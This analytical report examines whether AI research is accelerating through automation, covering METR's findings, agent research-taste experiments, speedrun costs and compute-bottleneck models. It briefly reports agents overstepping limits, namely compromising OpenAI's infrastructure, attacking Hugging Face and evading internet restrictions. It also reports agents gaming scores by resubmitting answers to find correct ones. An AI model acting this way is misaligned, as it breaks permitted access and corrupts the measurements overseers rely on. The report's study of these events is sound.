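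Unreleased models probably explain some of the rest. Thezvi argues that progress doesn't fit a single step up with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, though he thinks someone could make that case from public models alone. In Aschenbrenner's terms, a single step up would be a level effect, a one-off gain that doesn't keep progress accelerating. If thezvi is right, the public index should start to rise faster when Anthropic or its rivals release models of similar strength. If it doesn't, Anthropic's internal scores may reflect gains on particular benchmarks more than general ability.

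### How insiders and sceptics interpret the evidence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also warned that day-to-day acceleration was creating new dangers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hoped companies would slow down voluntarily and supported mandatory safety rules.

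Their warnings are better evidence that insiders take the acceleration seriously than of how large it is. Amodei's claim also covers the whole industry, while METR's detailed measurements cover only Anthropic.

METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, which concedes part of Naam's objection to benchmarks. Models could therefore be improving twice as fast on those tasks but much more slowly at deciding which experiments to run.

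Some people revised their views upward in response to METR's report. According to thezvi, METR's own team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Their surprise makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its finding. Thezvi himself thought the companies' statements and model releases had already made the acceleration obvious.

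### How the training pauses affect the record

AI companies also interrupted their own work in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The agents had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the same incident. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

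Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it announced in August. In September OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Such interruptions can make progress look slower than the research behind it. If the summer pause delayed GPT-6 Astra by one month, the 17 points gained since GPT-5 would have taken 12 months without the pause instead of 13, a pace of 17 points a year instead of 16. Releases that bunch together after a pause can make progress seem to speed up suddenly if an analyst starts counting during the pause.

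A pause on one model also doesn't stop a company's research. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra further, after early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, OpenAI used 59 percent less computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models and 17 percent more for reinforcement learning on other models. The increase offset about 85 percent of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. Researchers could keep testing ideas on other models and apply the results to Astra later, so the restrictions may have delayed Astra more than the research that would improve its successors.

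## Whether AI can choose and judge research

In experiments published between April and August 2026, agents picked useful experiments when they had a score to improve and each attempt took few resources. They did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what counts as a good answer. The third premise is that agents will acquire research taste, which requires both abilities.

### Four skills behind research taste

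"Research taste" covers several skills, and an agent may be good at one and poor at another. The table uses a project on why chatbots flatter their users as an example.

| Skill | Example | Whether a program can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Deciding that flattery deserves a year of work | Rarely, since the benefit may take years to appear |
| Choosing the next experiment | Deciding which of five training methods to try first | Often, if the experiment is short and produces a score |
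| Interpreting results | Deciding whether a better score reflects a real change | Partly, by repeating the experiment or using new test questions |
| Knowing when to stop | Dropping a method after three failures | Partly, but nobody learns what a fourth attempt would have found |

Automatic checks let a company train a model in a skill through reinforcement learning, which uses a score for each attempt. If an experiment takes half an hour and ends in a score, the company can collect thousands of scored attempts. It can't do that for choosing research problems, because each choice takes years to judge.

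People or other AI models can supply the missing scores, but the training is then only as good as their judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents' safety research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss.

Poor choices of experiment are also expensive. In *Athanor* (2026), agents spent four days researching how to improve already trained models. This cost about $11,800, with 9 percent going to the agents' reasoning and the rest to chip use for their experiments.

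### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses the next step in real research. It collected Claude Code sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had investigated open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a direction that sent the session off course for a while. Anthropic showed Claude models only the work before that point and asked them to suggest what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

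The judge preferred the suggestion of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51 percent of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was 64 percent. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 percent of those cases.

The choice of moments strongly affects both results. Suppose a model and a researcher each have a good idea half the time, independently of each other, and the judge splits ties evenly. When the researcher's idea was bad, the model wins whenever its own idea is good, and it wins half of the remaining cases, which are ties, for a total of 75 percent. When the researcher's idea was good, the model can only tie or lose, so it wins 25 percent. Claude's scores of 64 and about 20 percent are both lower than an equally good model would get.

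The two scores also imply that Claude would match researchers overall, winning half the time, only if about 68 percent of their decisions were detours. That calculation assumes every decision belongs to one of the two groups, but most real decisions probably belong to neither, and Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison with human judgement.

Using Claude as the judge could also distort the results, for instance if it favours suggestions that resemble its own. The second set of moments is some evidence against this, because a judge that simply favoured Claude would have done so there too. Hindsight bias is harder to rule out, because the judge was given the outcome of the researcher's step but had to estimate the outcome of the model's step, which nobody tried. This could make the model look too good when the researcher had gone wrong and too bad when the researcher had been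 right.

The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone, because the models were tested on the same moments with the same kind of judge. But with 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Anthropic didn't report a trend for the strong moments, where a rise would be better evidence that models were learning to match good decisions as well as avoid bad ones.

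### An open problem with a score

The next-step test covers single decisions. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on agents that made a long series of them. The agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can supervise it. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

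share recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score if trained on correct answers − weak model's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which were free to invent their own methods, recovered 97 percent within five days. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 worth of computing power and model access. At $150 an hour, two people working eight-hour days for a week would cost about $17,000, not counting computing power, so the agents weren't clearly cheaper.

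People chose the problem and how to score the results. They also gave each agent a different broad direction to start from, which led to faster progress and a better final result. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers.

Within those directions, the agents chose experiments sensibly. In development runs, they did worse when Wen and colleagues made them follow a fixed sequence of steps. When they could choose their own steps, they first ran small tests of the assumption behind an idea and started full training only if the assumption held.

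The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. For example, an agent could find the correct answer to a question by changing only that answer, resubmitting its work and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. People therefore still had to interpret the results by judging whether a high score meant a real advance.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked only on mathematics. Wen and colleagues then used Anthropic's production systems to try, on Claude Sonnet 4, a method that had earlier recovered 78 percent of the gap. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that they had adapted the method poorly, and noted that agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents work with.

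### Starting agents from human ideas

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents still benefited from human direction. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery, in small models. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. For all ten faults, the model trained with the agents' top-scoring method did better than the original model on a test the agents had never seen.

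For seven of the faults, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The highest of many noisy scores is usually higher than the method's true performance. If the scores had a standard error of 2 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest.

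Their other comparison is more relevant to research taste. In 30 runs, an agent started from one researcher's idea, and in another 30, it chose its own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either.

Opus 4.8 may need less direction than Opus 4.6, but they were tested on different tasks. Every team of agents began with a survey of published research, so the agents had many human ideas to draw on even when no person suggested one. In a test on flattery, removing the survey lowered the score by almost nine points, though Chen and colleagues ran that test only once.

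The agents mostly refined standard approaches. For flattery, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. The range of ideas shrank slightly over time while scores kept rising, so the agents apparently didn't need much variety to improve. The human ideas weren't clearly more original. An AI judge gave the agents' winning methods novelty scores of 39 for flattery and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas.

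Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a leading model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating and testing training data for it. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a safety audit, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full safety training. Sonnet 5's result on a production model was better than the earlier project's. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve the model's score on that same audit, which covered only ten faults.

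### A problem that people had already optimised

Agents may find improvements easily on a new task because nobody has looked for them yet. The NanoGPT speedrun is a harder test because volunteers have already looked. They compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

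METR (2026) compared the cost of further improvements made by people and by agents. It interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind every record. The interviews and the model's estimates both suggested that a 1 percent improvement takes roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let agents start from the March 2026 record and spend up to $10,000 on computing power and model access. The agents' costs in the table are calculated as if they spent the full amount.

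| Who made the improvement | Total improvement | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | – | about $2,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | about $6,700 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | about $10,000 |

Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. Their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

The agents were better value than people at small budgets. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement, and estimated it at $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These values imply that Opus 4.8 achieved an improvement of about 1.3 percent with its first $3,300 and very little more after that.

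These cost estimates are rough. METR left out the contributors' spending on chips, which was modest, but included the agents' experiments, which made up 70 to 90 percent of most agents' costs. Counting only the cost of running the model would lower Opus 4.8's cost to between $700 and $2,000 per percentage point, less than the human figure. The human figure is also uncertain. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would be $120 if a 1 percent improvement took $1,000 of human work, and $14,400 if it took $10,000.

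METR thought that a more efficient set-up would lower the cost but probably wouldn't increase the largest improvement the agents could find. The size of the improvements is therefore more informative than their cost.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the agents' ideas but described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them new combinations of a few settings. It also measured where the training program lost time and reorganised how the program loaded data, which was the maintainer's favourite idea.

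Human contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One explored for about 20 hours before finding a promising idea, then tuned it in three to five hours. The agents often started adjusting settings early in a run.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, or people working with agents. A person who supplied the ideas and left the tuning to an agent might do better than either alone.

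### Questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks that had no score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed from what a model expects. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model access and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

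The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote two complete papers. The original authors rejected both, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on data changes 1 out of 6.

The agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' early ones. The agents then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

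The other agent drew a much larger conclusion than its evidence supported. It tried a few ways of detecting changed data, and when they failed, it argued that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

Both agents were also poor at deciding when to stop. They dropped promising ideas after weak tests but never abandoned a failing project and started over. Each spent less than half of its budget for model access, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline.

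Separate AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and making smaller claims. If AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, companies could use their ratings as the missing score in training. This experiment can't establish whether they can, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done just as well.

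Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some core team members were known to doubt that runaway AI progress was near, which they disclosed. The original authors had worked on their papers for months, and nobody tested what a person could do in six days. Kirgis and colleagues replied that the agents left much of their budget unused and that the main criticisms concerned the agents' judgement rather than the amount of work.

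They repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a more realistic dataset but otherwise made many of the same mistakes, and it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days.

Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Even people who study AI closely underestimated the agents' engineering, so their doubts about research taste might also soon be outdated.

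Agents can keep a research project going for much longer with some supervision. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent worked on neural network design for about ten weeks. A person stepped in when necessary and spent one to two hours a day overseeing it during active periods.

### Whether taste is scarce or learnable

Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights and that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude already does well. It suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire, as they did the ability to explain jokes. Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's essay, makes a similar case in his newsletter. In *Automating AI Research*, he doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas but thinks it may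 not need them to automate its own development. He gives a probability of at least 60 percent that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

The history of the speedrun somewhat supports this view. METR (2026) sorted 77 records by how original their ideas were. Together, the records made training 31 times faster. Simple or moderately difficult ideas accounted for a factor of about 21, and because speed-ups multiply, the deeper ideas contributed a factor of only about 1.5.

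But many of the simple improvements relied on other people's research. One contributor made training 30 percent faster by switching to a newly released software component, which METR counted as a simple idea even though the component was sophisticated. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and new inventions 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR's AI-based estimates suggest that an invention takes about eight times as much work as a borrowed idea to produce the same improvement. A leading AI company has fewer outside ideas left to borrow, so it may depend more on invention than the speedrun did.

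The opposing view is that deciding what to work on is the scarce input, even if it takes little of a researcher's time. Faster execution would then help only as long as people kept supplying good research directions. This view isn't limited to people who doubt a rapid takeoff, since Lifland also expected a very fast takeoff to depend mostly on better taste.

Agents can partly make up for poor taste by trying more ideas. Wen and colleagues argue that when only the results count, researchers may need diverse ideas more than taste. How well this works depends on the cost of each test. Suppose that one in 50 of an agent's ideas works, and one in five of a good researcher's. If a test costs $20, the agent spends $1,000 per success, which a company can easily afford. If a test costs $1 million, the agent needs $50 million and the researcher $5 million. Researchers can often test an idea on a small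 model first, but they then have to judge whether the result will hold for a large one, which can be difficult, as the failed attempt to improve Claude Sonnet 4 shows.

The two views imply different results for the experiments in this section.

| Experiment | If taste develops like other skills | If direction is the scarce input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step test | Newer models improve at all kinds of moments | Newer models mainly avoid clear mistakes | From 51 to 64% at detours; about 20% at strong moments, with no trend reported |
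| Human directions for agents | They help less as models improve | They keep helping | They helped Opus 4.6 but not Opus 4.8, on different tasks |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Gains grow steadily with better models and larger budgets | Gains level off once the simple ideas run out | Newer models did better than older ones but gained only 1 to 1.5% |
| Unpublished papers | Newer models soon write acceptable papers | Engineering improves but the papers stay weak | Experts rejected both papers; a second model made similar mistakes |

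The experiment with human directions favours the first view, and the rejected papers favour the second. The speedrun supports parts of both. These results may depend less on taste in general than on how quickly and reliably an agent can find out whether an idea worked. Companies can keep training agents on tasks that give quick, reliable feedback. The third premise holds only if the judgement agents learn from those tasks carries over to questions nobody can currently score, or if AI reviewers become good enough to score them.

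Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their experiment with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The agents could already do the engineering, so better engineering alone would not settle the dispute. An agent would give stronger evidence of taste if it recognised a failing approach early, started again with a better one and produced a paper that the original authors would accept.

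## Whether computing power limits automated research

The fourth premise is that a fixed supply of chips wouldn't cap the gains from automated researchers. By late 2026 nobody could say how far it would hold them back. The first attempt to estimate this from AI companies' choices of staff and chips produced two opposite results. Which is closer to the truth depends largely on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in the largest models.

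### Why faster coding can lengthen the queue

Suppose a research team can write code for eight experiments a week and has enough chips to run ten. Coding agents raise the number it can code to 40 a week, but it can still run only ten, so 30 join the queue every week. If one idea in ten works and the team picks experiments at random, it goes from 0.8 successes a week to 1, or 1.25 times as many. If it could tell in advance which ideas would work, it would run all four good ones and have five times as many successes as it did without agents.

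Coding agents therefore help most when a company has the research taste to rank its ideas well, or when it can shrink its experiments so that more fit on the same chips. AI 2027's estimate of a fivefold speed-up relies on both.

### Where the computing power goes

AI research uses computing power in three ways. Experiments test ideas, usually in models much smaller than the ones a company sells. A final training run produces a model for release. Coding agents also need chips for inference, the process by which a language model generates every plan and line of code. Serving customers uses chips from the same supply.

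Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on running models for customers. About 10 percent of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The other 90 percent paid for experiments in a broad sense, including basic research, generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The totals come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also guessed that the largest run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for three to five and a half months.

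In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before selling shares.

| Company | Period | Spending on computing power for research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
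| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax can learn from leading labs' published work and released models, yet they spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI concludes that borrowed ideas don't remove the need for experiments. The table gives shares of spending rather than of computation done, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time. Agents could reduce some of that waste.

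Running agents is the newest of the three uses. Cunningham and colleagues report that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said the share of research computing power used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so it must have started at 1 percent or less. The level matters because a company that runs more agents has fewer chips left for the experiments they propose. A rise from 0.05 to 5 percent would have left most of the computing power for other research, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 percent would have taken half of it. Cunningham and colleagues interpret the growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to research, but they found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on running agents for research.

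### How well researchers can stand in for chips

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to describe how easily one input can replace another. A builder can dig a trench with ten people and shovels or with one person and an excavator. If excavators become cheaper, builders will use more of them and hire fewer people. A taxi company can't replace drivers with more cars, because every car on the road needs a driver.

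The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent. It is close to 0 for taxis and drivers, and well above 1 for workers and excavators digging trenches. When it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one eventually limits output. In AI research, labour can replace chips to the extent that careful thought lets researchers run fewer or smaller experiments, but the two are complements to the extent that every idea needs a large test.

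Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, built a model around this elasticity. The rate at which algorithms improve is

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of today's algorithms, K is the computing power for research, and L is the amount of research labour. F combines K and L into total research effort. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress, λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at once, and θ only sets the scale. Research effort has the form

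F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of computing power.

Whitfill and Wu then suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows along with A, while K stays fixed. Whether this leads to explosive growth depends on σ.

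| Elasticity σ | Condition for explosive growth | Result if φ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (substitutes) | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3, so growth explodes |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1−γ)λ > 1 | 0.9, so growth fades |
| Below 1 (complements) | φ > 1 | 0.5, so growth fades |

The values in the last column are invented, but they show how σ alone can change the outcome. When labour and chips are complements, K caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then explode only if φ is above 1, meaning each advance makes the next so much easier that even a fixed number of human researchers would cause an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

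### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and chips for the research it wanted to do. In that case

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is their average pay and r is the price of computing power. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, although the periods they list for the four companies add up to only 25.

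The first estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that chips and researchers are strong substitutes. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and companies bought so many more per employee that chips took up a growing share of spending.

The second estimate replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

E = x × (research computing power / training computing power)

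Here x measures how far researchers can rely on smaller experiments. If they can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. A company that quadruples both its research chips and its largest training run can run no more of these near-frontier experiments than before. The experiments also became more expensive relative to staff, because models grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies kept paying for them, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is well within the margin of error of zero, the value at which extra researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

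If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change σ. It changed σ greatly, which counts against the first estimate, but the data behind the second estimate are worse.

The figures for research computing power are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio were constant, because the method uses only changes over time. But the true ratio can evidently shift a lot within a year. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5's final run used less computing power than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on computing power for research and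 development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Assuming a constant ratio is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it means the number of near-frontier experiments never varies in the data. In addition, a figure that is always exactly three times research computing power is used to explain research computing power per employee. That is probably much of the reason the calculation explains 98 percent of the variation.

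The other data have problems too:

- Staff numbers include people who do no research.
- Only DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early ones give total spending on staff. Whitfill and Wu estimated the rest from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- They also had to guess which chips each company was using in a given year.
- The model treats all researchers as equally able and equally fast, so it can't capture AI researchers that think better or faster than people.

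Whitfill and Wu repeated their analysis with different choices and describe the results as qualitatively similar. An important exception is that the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. An estimate below 1 indicates complements, but 0.89 is too close to 1 to rule out substitutes.

### Whether small experiments are enough

The two estimates conflict because they rest on different assumptions about whether ideas that work in small models also work in large ones. If they do, a company can test thousands of ideas using small models, and raw computing power is the better measure. If many ideas have to be tried near full size, the number of large experiments matters more. Agents have already had this problem with a method that worked well in small models but gave no measurable gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

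In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence of the same problem in the history of language models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a model's initial training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for models as large as the leading ones. Over five years, those rates would compound to gains of about 8 times for small models and 98 times for large ones. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore occur only when companies also build bigger models.

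Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case. Forecasters usually multiply the quality of algorithms, A, by training computing power, T, to get a model's ability. In the extreme case, ability is instead T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If A and T are both 100, ability is 10,000 by either rule. If automated researchers then make algorithms ten times better with the same chips, the usual rule gives 100,000. The extreme rule still gives 10,000, and the better algorithms have no effect until the company has more chips.

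Computing power is unlikely to stay fixed. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But worldwide investment in AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that models can keep growing as they have only if the overall construction of computing capacity accelerates, which would take dramatic economic changes. If algorithms depend on scale as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a slowdown in chip supply would also slow progress in software, making automated researchers less effective when a company most needed them to make up for scarce chips.

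Tom Davidson of Forethought lowered one of his estimates of the returns to software research because researchers may have been picking the easiest discoveries at each new scale of hardware. They couldn't do that if the hardware stopped growing.

A more hopeful explanation for the same history is that companies expected to have more chips every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers facing a long-term limit on computing power might work on getting more out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. AI might also get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, which would raise x in Whitfill and Wu's formula. A company could train a model to forecast the outcome of training runs, because every finished run supplies a correct answer to train on.

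### Davidson's reply to the bottleneck argument

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is Davidson's answer to researchers at Epoch AI, who had pointed out that labour and capital are complements in much of the economy. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity at 0.7. If AI research were similar, there would be a limit to how fast unlimited numbers of perfect AI researchers could go. For an elasticity below 1, the formula for research effort gives

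maximum speed-up = (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ))

The table follows Davidson in giving labour and computing power equal weight (γ = 0.5). The last column matches his limits, and the other two apply the same formula to smaller increases. Today's pace is 1, and computing power stays fixed.

| Elasticity | Pace with twice the labour | With 30 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2 |
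| 0.71 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 5.5 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 11.7 | No limit |

Davidson thinks a limit below 10 is implausible and even 30 seems low. Like AI 2027's forecasters, he expects abundant labour to get far more out of the same chips. He therefore expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could stop it later.

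Davidson gives several reasons why factories are a poor guide. Studies of manufacturing typically cover changes of about twofold in the amount of labour per machine, while automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Businesses adapt over time, so estimates of the elasticity of substitution over longer periods tend to be closer to 1. People might take decades to reorganise an industry around abundant labour, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

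Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the computing power each one takes. Forethought had made a similar point in its earlier report on the software intelligence explosion. If training a model to a given level takes half as much computing power, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms improve the largest models by the same proportion, so the number of experiments near the frontier doesn't change.

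Davidson replies that progress in algorithms hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite support the claim that this number has fallen. Training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year, while total AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. At those rates, the number of possible full-size runs falls by 18 to 34 percent a year. But the world total may be the wrong measure. If the leading companies took a growing share of the chips, each of them may have been able to run as many large experiments as before.

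The weak point in Davidson's case is that he rules out low limits mainly because he finds them implausible, which is what the sceptics dispute. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit. His limits also depend on the equal weights. If computing power had a weight of two-thirds, an elasticity of 0.83 would limit the speed-up to about 8 times instead of 32, and he considers a limit that low implausible.

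Overall, he estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that better software alone could, within a year, produce gains that would otherwise require at least 100,000 times as much computing power for training.

### Lambert's practical brakes

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Tülu 3, draws on his experience building models to dispute AI 2027 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. He argues that faster coding and more efficient use of chips would speed up research as much as AI 2027 predicts only if nothing else slowed it down. He thinks much of the real work consists of looking through data, building intuitions and sometimes risking a large run on a hunch. His team found that a small set of artificial instruction-following examples also improved Tülu 3's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, and no score would have led an agent to it.

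In a long reply under the essay, a reader points out that AI 2027 already allows for this, because its larger multipliers come from AI that does the messy parts of research better than people. The reader believes a rapid takeoff is likely but expects superhuman coders to speed up research only about threefold instead of fivefold.

Lambert's second reason to expect slower progress is the cost of computing power. Chips are scarce at every leading company, and most of them are used for fairly predictable improvements to the next model. He thinks managers are unlikely to give automated researchers free use of computing power worth billions of dollars. One reply is that successful automated researchers would save a company more chips than they used, by speeding up the decline in the cost of running a model at a given level of performance. That cost was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a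 year, depending on the task.

OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that managers will move chips to agents quickly once agents are useful. But letting agents write code for people's experiments is a much smaller commitment than letting them decide which large experiments to run.

Lambert also proposed a test of his view. If research had a strong feedback loop, companies would put their chips into it, so a shift in the share of chips from research to serving customers would be evidence against an explosion. Epoch AI's figures imply that research and development took about 74 percent of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 and about 54 percent in 2025. These figures are rough, because they combine separate estimates and the 2025 research figure is a projection. The drop fits Lambert's prediction, but OpenAI's research spending still nearly doubled. A company with fast-growing sales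 also needs more chips for customers, however well its research is going.

### Whether laboratories lack ideas, people or chips

Judging by their own reports, the laboratories don't seem short of ideas. Anthropic says its staff come up with more ideas than the company can pursue. OpenAI researchers posted fewer requests for technical assistance, so coding help seems to have become less scarce there.

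Chips appear to be in constant demand. When OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, other models took up most of the freed capacity within a week. A backlog of experiments waiting for chips would explain this, but a company might also fill spare capacity with work of little value.

METR's assessment of Anthropic found that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration there. This is the best evidence that progress can speed up without an unusual increase in chips. But Anthropic's chip supply was still growing, so its record doesn't show what would happen if the supply stayed fixed.

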